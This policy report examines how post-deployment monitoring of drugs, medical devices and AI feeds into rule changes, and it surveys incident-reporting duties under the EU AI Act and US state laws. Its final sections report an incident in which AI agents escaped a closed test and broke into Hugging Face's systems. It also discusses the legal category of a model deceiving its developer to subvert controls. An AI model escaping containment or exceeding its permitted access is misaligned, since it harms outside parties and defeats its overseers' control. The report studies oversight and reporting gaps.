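# How monitoring of deployed AI could change AI rules: evidence from drugs, medical devices and online platforms

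## What it takes for monitoring to change a rule

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and analysing evidence about a product or an AI system after people have begun to use it. Regulators of medicines and aircraft have done this for decades, and lawmakers now expect it for online platforms and AI as well. This is largely because a regulator must estimate what a rule will cost and achieve before it takes effect, and often before anyone knows how people will use the technology. *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis* (Wiener and Bennear, 2019) quotes a description of that moment as the one "when the least is known". It also reports that studies of official forecasts have found both overestimates and underestimates of benefits and costs.

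General-purpose AI models make the problem harder because companies release them into settings that no test fully reproduces. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, argues that the most serious risks often emerge only after release, and cites social media as a warning. No law required the platforms to monitor or report harms systematically, so policymakers saw little of those harms until crises over issues such as mental health forced them to react.

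Several laws now include a commitment to learn from use, but most of the evidence on how often that learning changes the rules comes from a few regimes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new drug in the United States, oversees medical devices, and collects reports of harm from both once they are on sale. The EU Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in October 2022, sets duties for online platforms. The heaviest duties apply to very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The EU AI Act, from June 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use and adds separate duties for general-purpose models.

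### Three kinds of evidence

An adverse event report records harm that followed the use of a product. The person who files it doesn't have to prove that the product caused the harm. For example, a doctor who sees a rash after a patient starts a new drug can report it and let others determine the cause.

Incident databases collect events in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. Laws and databases differ on whether to include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which favours a government-run adverse event reporting system for AI, notes that the usual term is "adverse events" in medicine and "incidents" in transport and workplace safety. A database's contents depend heavily on who supplies them. The AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries,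 uses a machine-learning model to find incidents in the news, so it usually misses events that no journalist covered.

Usage telemetry is the data that a provider's systems record about how people use its product and how the product behaves. It does not depend on a user noticing harm and deciding to complain. Unlike the other two sources, it can also supply a figure for exposure, or how much people use the product. Forty complaints may be alarming if a service has fifty thousand users but may be unremarkable if it has fifty million. Companies hold most of this information about AI, as Stanford HAI points out, and outsiders cannot see it.

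### From an event to a changed rule

Between a harmful event and a new rule lie six steps.

1. Capture: a person or a system records the event.
2. Detection: an analyst finds a safety signal in the records, meaning evidence of a possible new link between a product and a harm that is strong enough to be worth investigating.
3. Investigation: someone works out whether the product caused the harm, and how.
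4. Trigger: a condition or a date obliges an authority to examine the evidence or to act.
5. Action on a product: the authority imposes a measure on one product or company.
6. Change of a general rule: a lawmaker or regulator amends a rule that binds a whole class of products or companies.

Real cases do not always follow this order. An authority may suspend a product during the investigation, and a fixed review date may come before any signal appears.

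An invented case shows how easily the process can stop. A company sells a chatbot that pharmacies put on their websites, and it occasionally tells a parent to give a child the adult dose of a cough medicine. Most of the children are drowsy for a day and recover. Parents who blame the drowsiness on the illness don't report it, so there is no record. Even if forty parents complain, some go to the pharmacy, some to the drug's manufacturer and some to a consumer agency. The pattern goes unnoticed because nobody has all forty complaints, and nobody outside the company knows how many questions about doses the chatbot has answered.

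If an analyst spots the problem anyway, the investigator needs the conversations themselves to learn whether the fault lay in the underlying model, the pharmacy's instructions to it or the way parents phrased the question. But the company deleted its logs after thirty days. Even if the logs had survived and the cause had been clear, the agency might still have left the case unexamined, because it had no duty to review it. If the agency does act, it orders only this company to make its chatbot ask for the patient's age. Five competitors that built on the same model leave their chatbots unchanged, because no general rule requires chatbots to ask.

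### One product or the whole class

The last two steps are easy to confuse, and much of what is called regulatory learning is only the fifth step, action on a product. Label changes, recalls, orders and fines are all actions of this kind. They can save lives, and may be all that matters to the people harmed by that product, but they do not change other companies' obligations. A change to a general rule does, whether it is made through an amendment to a law, a regulation, a classification or an official code. If competitors copy an order out of caution, that is still action on a product, because nothing obliges them to do so and they can stop at any time.

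Changing a rule also requires different powers from enforcing one against a single company. An agency can usually order a company to act under existing rules. To change the rules, a US agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and be ready to defend the result in court. In the EU, the Parliament and the Council of member states must agree to amend a law, except where the law lets the European Commission adjust certain parts through a delegated act. Even an agency's power over a single company can weaken with time. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes a significant drop in the FDA's ability to act once a drug has reached the market, although the agency can still monitor the drug and use recalls.

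A general rule can stay in force after the knowledge behind it has changed. The International Risk Governance Council's conference report *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016) gives an example from the engineer Granger Morgan. When manufacturers began casting metal parts, regulators required extra metal as a margin against uncertainty. That requirement remains, even though engineers now understand casting well.

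### A test for cause

When a rule changes after monitoring has found a problem, the order of events is only weak evidence that the monitoring caused the change. *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) makes this point about disasters, which people widely assume to drive regulation. Some disasters produce little regulatory change (its tentative examples are mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy), and rules sometimes change with no disaster beforehand, as with the US programme against acid rain in 1990. Even when a new rule does follow a crisis, the sequence alone does not show how the change came about.

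Monitoring should be credited with changing a rule only if the evidence from it came before the decision to change the rule, the rule-maker cited that evidence, and no scandal, trial, lawsuit or leak explains the change better.

Each check has weaknesses. Officials can cite data to justify a decision they have already made, and they can be influenced by a finding they don't cite. The third check requires judgement, especially when monitoring data and public outrage arrive together, as they may in a case like that of Vioxx, a painkiller its manufacturer withdrew in 2004. The test is strict and will miss some real influence, but that seems better than crediting monitoring with too much, since agencies and companies both have reasons to overstate what their monitoring achieves.

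The EU's AI Act changed substantially in response to a technology in use, but this change does not meet the test. Schrepel (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation*, recounts that the draft of April 2021 classified AI systems by intended purpose, such as education or law enforcement, and attached duties to each level of risk. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. One model could now help with a diagnosis, write a poem and produce software, so it did not fit a classification by purpose. The European Parliament responded by adding a chapter on general-purpose models, which attaches duties to a model's capabilities. The evidence was a public product launch, which no monitoring system had to detect, and the law was still a draft. Schrepel argues that if the EU had adopted the law before that launch, the Act's structure would have been fixed too early to fit such models.

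### Planned adaptive regulation

A body of theory covers how to design rules that respond to evidence. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) reserves the term "planned adaptation" for policies that commit in advance to a fresh re-evaluation and systematically gather new facts for it. IRGC's *A short introduction to 'Planned Adaptive Regulation'* (2015) adds the requirement that policymakers plan both early in the policy's design. The term therefore excludes policies that schedule a review without gathering data for it, or that collect data no review will use.

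McCray and his co-authors then assembled 32 US initiatives that had reportedly set out to revise existing rules, most of them in environment, health and safety. They excluded more than half because they could not confirm that anyone had carried them out or because the initiatives touched only minor requirements. Six of those excluded were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Among the remainder, some agencies had changed rules without collecting fresh evidence on their effects, which the researchers call "changing without learning". Others had collected evidence but not used it to change rules. The US road safety agency, for example, had published a series of studies on how its past rules had worked, yet the staff the researchers interviewed knew of no case in which the agency had used one to adjust a rule. An AI incident database would have the same problem if regulators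 had no process for using it to revise rules.

Five of the 32 programmes met the definition. They covered air pollution, aircraft safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. The share for regulation in general is, if anything, lower, because the candidates were found by informal inquiry, starting from programmes with some reputation for revising rules.

The air pollution programme is the most developed of the five. Since the late 1970s, US law has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health standards for six common pollutants every five years. The agency's research staff compile the science on a pollutant, and a committee of outside specialists checks their work before policy officials consider whether to propose a different standard. For airborne particles, Congress also funded ten years of research for the coming reviews. As a result,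 the standard changed which particles it covered. It first covered total particles, in effect visible smoke, then particles under 10 micrometres across when studies tied the harm to smaller ones, and later those under 2.5 micrometres.

The EPA has often missed its five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after a court ordered it to. The lawsuits explain when a review took place, but the research better explains what the new standard was, so the lawsuits do not make this example fail the third check above. A legal deadline that outsiders can enforce may help such a system work.

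McCray and colleagues draw two further lessons from the five cases. First, in all five, one body assesses the evidence and another decides on the rule. Second, a scheduled review creates demand for knowledge, because researchers and their funders have little reason to study whether a rule's assumptions were right while everyone treats the rule as permanent.

The alternative is to wait until a rule visibly fails, or its opponents destroy its legitimacy, and events force a revision. Revision in a crisis can be fast and far-reaching, but it tends to happen when careful thought is difficult. *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy* (2021) describes this pattern in finance, where legislators write major laws just after a crash, with little information about its causes, and then find the laws hard to change while financial innovation continues. It proposes sunset clauses, under which a law expires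 on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A crisis also doesn't guarantee substantive change. *Policy Shock* collects cases from oil spills to financial crashes, in which responses range from cosmetic gestures that hide inaction to tighter standards.

Planned and crisis-driven revision overlap, since a crisis can lead to institutions for planned learning. A 1975 law made the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, independent of the transport department. The law came after cargo doors on DC-10 aircraft had failed in flight and critics said officials had resisted the board's recommendations.

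Kenneth Oye, who co-wrote the 2010 survey, offered some reasons at the IRGC conference why planned revision is rare, even if it is better. Regulators prefer to keep standards they fought hard to win, and they worry that frequent revision will look arbitrary and encourage demands for deregulation. Established firms have adapted to the existing rules and suspect that any revision will only make them stricter. Oye concluded that regulators often need clearly defined trigger events before the public will accept reform. Some officials also told McCray's team that re-examining old rules was a luxury when the budget barely covered new ones.

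Adaptive rules also face an objection of principle, because people and companies need to know what the law requires of them. Schrepel, who favours such rules, concedes that a law officials can alter at will invites arbitrary enforcement. He would therefore settle in advance how the law may change. He wants a statute to include a means of observing how it performs, triggers for revision, defined routes for making the revision, and institutions that learn from the experience. IRGC makes a similar case to investors, arguing that a fixed rule in a changing field is less stable than it looks because it tends to end in an abrupt overhaul.

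Lawmakers also have to choose how much of a rule's adaptation to plan in advance. At Harvard Kennedy School's seminar *Adaptive Regulation* (2019), Jonathan Wiener described options ranging from crisis response through experiments and periodic review to fully planned adaptation. Officials may keep discretion over each change, or the law may adjust automatically, as when a statute ties a tax threshold to inflation. Automatic adjustment works for numbers, but it would not have corrected a classification like the one in the first draft of the AI Act.

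Lori Bennear and Wiener, in The Regulatory Review's *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (2021), counted at least 20 US statutes that call for review every so many years and at least 20 more that call for it "periodically" or "from time to time". Agencies carry out these reviews inconsistently. Interviews with agency staff suggested that agencies are more likely to do them when a statute requires the review and names the interval. The agencies that did it best had the data and staff to monitor continuously, and so avoided "a last-minute dash" before the due date. Bennear and Wiener found that legislators seldom explain the interval they choose. They reason that reviews should be more frequent where conditions change quickly and there is more to learn, and less frequent where each review costs more. By that reasoning, AI rules need shorter intervals than most.

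The FDA's experience shows that having a monitoring system is not enough. At the 2016 conference, Oye listed thalidomide and Vioxx among failures in nominally adaptive systems. McCray and colleagues count the agency's long-standing surveillance of drugs on sale as only a weak form of planned adaptation, and the weakness they describe begins with collecting reports. A busy doctor has to suspect the drug based on a few patients, doubt a treatment he or she chose, and find time to file a report.

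## Reports of harm from drugs and medical devices

In the United States, the companies that make and sell a drug are legally required to report harm from it, while doctors and patients may report if they choose.

Suppose a woman starts a new arthritis drug and develops jaundice three weeks later. Her doctor can report it to the FDA directly or tell the manufacturer. If the reaction is serious (for example, it kills, disables or hospitalizes someone) and is not listed on the drug's label, the company must report it to the FDA within 15 calendar days of hearing about the case. The company includes other cases in periodic reports, which it files quarterly for the first three years after the drug's approval and yearly after that.

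A valid report needs only an identifiable patient, a person who reports, a suspect drug and a reaction. The form also has fields for details such as the patient's age and weight, the dose, the treatment dates, other medicines and the outcome. It has no field for how many people took the same drug without trouble, so data on how many people took the drug must come from other sources. The report then enters a database that analysts search for drug-reaction pairs that appear more often than expected.

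From 2012 until early 2026 that database was FAERS, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System. On 11 March 2026, according to FDA's *New safety information or potential signals*, the agency moved the data to a new platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). The FDA had been processing about 6 million reports a year across seven databases, covering all the products it regulates. AEMS publishes reports in real time, whereas the older systems published them quarterly. Faster publication will help people who search the reports, but it doesn't give anyone a new reason to file one. The agency planned to add device reports by the end of May, but in July The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still used the device database under its old name. Most published research also uses the old names.

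Device reports follow a different process. Suppose the same woman's insulin pump delivers too large a dose and puts her in hospital. The hospital must report a serious injury to the manufacturer within ten working days, and must also tell the FDA if a patient dies. The manufacturer must report the event to the FDA within 30 days of learning of it. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The deadline is five working days when the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

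These reports go into MAUDE, the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database. Each includes an event type (death, injury or malfunction), codes for what went wrong, and a written account. Hospitals don't have to report malfunctions, and individual doctors and patients don't have to report anything. *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026) cites a count in which manufacturers, reporting on their own products, filed almost 97% of device reports and voluntary reporters filed 0.7%.

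### Missing and late reports

The usual estimate of how many adverse drug reactions go unreported comes from a 2006 review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir. They gathered 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reactions people had reported with those researchers found by looking for them. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%, so anyone estimating total reactions from the number of reports would multiply by about six at the low end of that range and by fifty at the high end. Hospitals' internal records have a similar gap. *FDA fails to protect Americans from medical device industry*, from the Washington think tank CEPR, cites an estimate that hospital incident systems captured 14% of adverse events of all kinds in 2008.

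No comparable figure exists for devices, but surveys of health workers also suggest underreporting. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* (2026) pooled studies in which about 45% of health professionals had come across an adverse event involving a device and about 17% had ever reported one. Results varied widely between studies, and the two figures come from overlapping but different sets of studies, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to underreporting.

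Lateness is easier to measure, because the form has a field for the date the manufacturer learned of the event. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, compared that date with the date the FDA received the report. They covered all 4,432,548 initial manufacturer reports to MAUDE from September 2019 to December 2022, which came from 3,028 manufacturers. Of these reports, 13,587 concerned deaths, about 1.55 million concerned injuries and about 2.87 million concerned malfunctions.

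| When the FDA received the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown: date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The late reports included 1,004 deaths and 198,051 injuries. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on the highest-risk class of device were late, compared with 6.9% of those on the lowest-risk class.

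Some accounts of the study overstate how many reports were late. BMJ Group's press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, put the number of late reports at over 1.2 million, and Price writes that almost a third were late. Both count the undated reports as late, along with the 600,497 known to be late. Nobody can tell when the undated reports were due, so the late share is between 13.5% and 29%, assuming that manufacturers gave honest dates for the rest.

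Three manufacturers filed 54.8% of the late reports: Becton Dickinson (25.2%), Medtronic (19.5%) and Dentsply (10.1%) (Schneider 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). Late reports also tended to arrive in large batches. One glucose monitor accounted for 7% of all late reports. Its manufacturer had filed other reports on time at a steady rate, then sent all the late ones in the month it recalled the device. An analyst watching those reports would have seen nothing unusual until the company had already decided to act.

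Everhart's team could not establish why companies were late. Some may have held back damaging information, and others may have needed time to verify events. Becton Dickinson told MedTech Dive, a trade publication, that its reports came from a review of 2 million service records, some dating to 2018, which it carried out after an inspection in March 2020, and not from delayed customer complaints. If that is right, the deadline has a weakness, because the 30 days run from when a company becomes aware of an event, and a company that never searches its service records may never be late.

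### Reports outside public view

For two decades the FDA also let some manufacturers keep individual device reports out of MAUDE. Under its alternative summary reporting programme, an exempt company sent the agency a quarterly spreadsheet of certain events instead of a separate report on each. The agency granted 108 exemptions and received more than 6 million reports this way between 1997 and June 2019, according to MedTech Dive.

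The FDA had this information, but doctors, patients and outside researchers did not. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm*, an investigation published in 2019, found that companies had reported more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions through the programme in 2017 alone. Someone who wanted the details could file a freedom of information request, which might take two years. An FDA spokeswoman replied that the exemptions let staff review events more efficiently without lowering the quality of the review. That is plausible for a well-known fault that produces thousands of near-identical reports, but less persuasive when a surgeon searches MAUDE before choosing a device and is reassured by finding few reports.

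The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the data. The press coverage probably hastened this, although the agency says it had been winding the programme down since 2017. In 2017 it began to require a public "companion" report giving the total number of events in each quarterly summary. In August 2018 it opened a separate scheme that allows quarterly summaries of malfunctions for many kinds of device (Citeline, *Makers Of An Array Of Devices Can Now Report Malfunctions In Summaries*).

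The FDA continued summary reporting after 2019 through exemptions it never published, according to a BMJ study from November 2026 that Kenner (2026) describes in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*. In 57% of the summary reports, the manufacturer described an adverse event "without identified device or use problem", and in 38% it entered "insufficient information" as the device problem. In 11%, the report wrongly stated that it covered a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

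Vague entries are common in MAUDE as a whole. openFDA, the agency's public data service, lists 67,215 uses of the code "without identified device or use problem" between May and September 2026, making it the fourth most frequent problem code. Manufacturers chose the code "no appropriate term available" another 14,605 times.

### AI-enabled devices

The FDA had authorised about 950 devices with AI functions by August 2024, and more than 1,350 by January 2026. These devices fall under the same reporting system as hip implants and infusion pumps. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) searched MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device reports, for reports on such devices. Their final dataset contained 823 devices and 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023.

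Two products account for 594 of those reports, or 63%. One is a laboratory system that identifies microbes grown from patients' samples, and the other is a blood glucose monitor used with a phone app. Babic and colleagues also state that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, and Price repeats this figure in slightly different form. Their own table doesn't support it, because the five largest product categories account for only 824 of the 943 reports, or 87%. Either way, most of the evidence concerns a handful of products, and there is very little about the rest. The two products with the most reports may not be especially faulty, since their manufacturers may report more diligently.

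The reports that do exist are thinner than those for other devices, as the shares of missing entries in Babic and colleagues show.

| Field | Missing, AI devices | Missing, devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the event | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

(The counts they give for the second field come to 65%, still well above 43%.) Where the event happened matters more for AI than for a hip implant, because a model that works in one hospital can fail in another with different patients.

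Event types are also unreliable. Manufacturers classed two of the 943 reports as deaths, both involving the glucose monitor, but the relative who called did not blame the device in either case. A heart scan analysis that missed a patient's disease was classed as an injury, although the manufacturer traced the mistake to a human analyst. Reports about patients who died are also sometimes classed as something else. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, reported on a review of 1,000 MAUDE reports on all kinds of devices. In that review, 23% of the reports about patients who had died were not classed as deaths.

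The number of reports would not show which of these devices are most dangerous, even if every field in the reports were correct. Many of the 231 reported malfunctions of the glucose monitor were user errors, such as using an expired test strip. A platform for monitoring hospital patients remotely had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send an emergency alert to the intended recipients.

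Researchers also struggle to identify which reports involve AI. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) sorted MAUDE reports by international problem codes, which group all software faults, including those in AI, into a single category out of 27. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes similar problems in several countries' databases. Because device names carry no code for AI, the researchers had to screen reports by hand. They tried to automate the screening with language-processing software, but it was not accurate enough.

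### Errors that are not malfunctions

A manufacturer must report a malfunction when a device fails to perform as intended in a way that could cause or contribute to death or serious injury. This definition works for a pump that stops, but it fits poorly with software that outputs probabilities, as an example from Babic and colleagues shows. If a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the device has not necessarily malfunctioned, since one in five patients with that score should be healthy. But if it gives the same 80% to a hundred patients and only 30 have the disease, it is miscalibrated. Each of the 70 healthy patients, taken alone, could still be the expected one in five, so a system that collects cases one at a time cannot capture this fault.

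Drift creates the same problem. The mix of patients can change while the link between symptoms and disease stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift, or that link can change, which they call concept drift. Price's example is software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. When the coronavirus pandemic filled hospitals with a different population in 2020, the software's predictions became much worse. It was still running as its developers had built it, so there was no breakdown to report.

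Bias can be detected only by comparing a device's results across similar patients. Babic and colleagues imagine a skin cancer tool that has learned to react to the contrast between a mole and the skin around it, and so raises more false alarms for paler patients. A doctor could learn little about this bias from one false alarm. It helps to know how the tool performed across groups when it was new, but that information is scarce. Price cites a study of 903 authorised devices in which fewer than a third came with results by sex and under a quarter with results by age. Evidence of benefit is even scarcer. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found only three devices that researchers had evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission.

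A tool can also fail because it doesn't suit the work. If emergency doctors find a triage tool useless, they will probably ignore it, and few would think to report that as a malfunction. An alert that is useful in one hospital may be a nuisance in another, where staff learn to dismiss it. Price cites a study of FDA reports on machine-learning devices. Most of the reports concerned technical faults, but those about human use or workflow were four times as likely to involve harm to a patient.

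Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, concludes that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed. An error is likely to be reported only when it injures a particular patient and the link to the software is obvious, and even then it may not be. The reporting rules don't cover poor performance for one group or a bad fit with a hospital's routines. A hospital that notices such problems has no easy way to tell others and gains nothing by doing so. Insurers seldom pay for continuous performance monitoring, so poorer hospitals can't afford it and richer ones have little incentive to do it.

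Price's argument is based on law and incentives, and nobody has measured how many errors go unnoticed. The small number of AI reports fits this argument, but it would also fit devices that rarely hurt anyone. Some faults are noticed, since companies recall AI devices, often within a year of clearance. The case for Price's view rests on the sepsis and calibration examples, which show that errors could be large and frequent without producing a single reportable event.

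### What a reporting duty needs

A reporting deadline works only if companies also have to look for events. Becton Dickinson's explanation suggests pairing the 30-day limit with a duty to search complaints and service records, which an inspector could check. Everhart and colleagues propose that the FDA start with the enforcement powers it already has, from seizing products to criminal prosecution. They also propose that the agency or an outside group publish the names of manufacturers with many late reports.

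The reports also need a source other than the manufacturer. In RAPS's *Study calls for proactive surveillance*, Madris Tomes, who owns a company that makes software for searching device reports, argues that doctors should report faulty devices directly to the FDA, with a copy to the manufacturer. Tomes also wants every report to include the device's unique identifier, and wants the agency to stop redacting it. For AI, the identifier would have to include the software version, since an update can introduce or remove a fault.

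Some of the evidence has to describe groups of patients. *Vigilance reporting requirements*, from the UK medicines and devices regulator (MHRA), already covers part of this by telling manufacturers to report trends as well as single serious incidents. Babic and colleagues propose that makers of AI devices file a quarterly update whenever they have significantly changed the training data or the conditions of use. The update would also report results for different groups of patients and whether similar patients receive similar outputs. However, a company may not know that its patients have changed, so the update would reveal only drift that someone has looked for. It would be more useful if it also included how often people used the device, a figure MAUDE has never had.

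All of this adds paperwork, which the FDA was trying to reduce when it first accepted summaries. Summaries can work for common, well-understood faults if each one states how many events it covers, names the device and the problem, and is open to the public. The 2026 BMJ study found summaries that did not meet the first two conditions, filed under exemptions that the public could not see.

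## Incident reporting duties and public databases for AI

Laws on AI incidents, like the rules for medical devices, put the main duty to report on the company that makes the product. As of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws. These laws are all too new for anyone to count how often reports change a rule, but their definitions of an incident already determine which events an authority will hear about.

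### The EU's two duties

The EU AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk AI systems and another for the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or assesses loan applicants, and AI that performs a safety function in transport or robot-assisted surgery.

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of such a system (the company that developed it, or sells it under its own name) must report serious incidents to a product regulator in the country where they occurred. The deadline is 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Within these limits, the provider must report as soon as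 it finds a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and may send an incomplete report first. National authorities must pass every report to the Commission immediately, so the Commission should eventually see them all.

This wording may exclude some serious incidents, such as a power cut that engineers repair overnight, which is arguably not irreversible. The fundamental rights heading is broad but hard to apply to individual cases. A CV-sorting tool that ranks women lower could fall under it, but no single rejected applicant could show the pattern, just as no single patient could show that a diagnostic device was miscalibrated. As with device reports, the reporting period starts only when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. Article 72 partly addresses this weakness by requiring providers of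 high-risk systems to monitor them after sale.

For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Injuries go through the EU's device rules instead.

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it is a duty on providers of high-risk systems, so it can have little effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply. In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed those rules, but not Article 73. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, education and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Even then, the Act will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly, although providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that sells the same CV-sorting tool unchanged from 2027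 onwards might never have to report an incident with it.

In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the amendment, lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and delays in setting up the national bodies meant to supervise the rules. Preparations for incident reporting were also late. In July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, only a few member states had told the Commission whom to contact about the Act. The Commission had not yet issued its final guidance on Article 73, which was due in August 2025.

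The second duty has applied since August 2025. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most powerful ones, to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The Act gives no number of days, but a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines, including five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, signatories also agree to set up the processes and staff needed to track incidents.

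Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office will also receive, with some exceptions, Article 73 reports on high-risk systems whose provider made the underlying model and on AI built into very large online platforms.

### The American state laws

No US federal law clearly requires a developer to report an incident in which its AI escapes control. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones. They must report a "critical safety incident", which is any of the following:

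1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
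4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The developer has 15 days to report an incident to the California Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to report it to an appropriate authority.

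New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that both laws use essentially the same definition but allow only 72 hours to report an incident. An earlier version of the New York law tied reporting to critical harm, defined as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

| Duty | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Applies from |
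|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities; AI Office for some systems | 2, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | August 2026 formally; December 2027 or August 2028 in practice |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office | No undue delay; Code of Practice sets limits in days | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | January 2026 |
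| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | State authorities | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | State authorities | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |

The federal government may add its own reporting process. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It then put a senior defence official in charge of designing the reporting process. Until that exists, American reports will go to separate state offices, and no agency is certain to see them all.

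### The Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their closed environment during an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed its part voluntarily, and an outside organisation later investigated. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, but many observers found the breach more worrying than earlier cases of models cheating in tests because it affected a company that had no part in the test. Regulators would surely want to know about such an event.

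*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) checks the breach against the three states' shared definition. The definition's first three categories require actual harm, so they do not apply. The fourth has three conditions, and the breach may fail at least one.

The first condition is deception. The agents evaded limits their developer had set, which may count as deception, but they may also just have used every means available to finish the task. Public accounts in July did not show whether they had tried to hide what they did. The second condition, that the event fell outside a test designed to provoke it, is easier to meet, because OpenAI had not set out to provoke an attack on a real company. The third condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet, because a break-in without injuries is far from the mass casualties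 the law is meant to address.

California officials also said the incident fell below their threshold, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

Arnold and Llerena object mainly that the definition delays reporting. It often takes an investigation to find out whether a model deceived anyone, or whether an event points to a greater danger, and the state laws leave the developer to settle those questions before it has to report the event. The laws also require little more in a report than the date and a short summary.

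In the EU, OpenAI did notify the authorities, but commentators disagree about whether it had to. In the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the July incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta are less sure even about the July incident. They cite the Lawfare article for the view that the Act's definition arguably would not cover the breach, although the article concludes that it was reportable. Commission guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but are not binding.

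A similar incident might not have to be reported under the Act, for several reasons. The definition mostly requires that harm has already happened. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes another case involving OpenAI's agents, in which nothing was stolen and nobody demonstrated measurable harm. OpenAI reported it, but TNW could not establish which obligation required this and found no deadline that clearly applied. TNW also notes that the duties in Article 55 begin when a company places a model on the market. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal one it had never released.

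The Act also exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. The Code of Practice may narrow these gaps, because act legal reads its commitments as covering a model's whole life, not only its deployment. But the Code is a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and only signatories have made those commitments.

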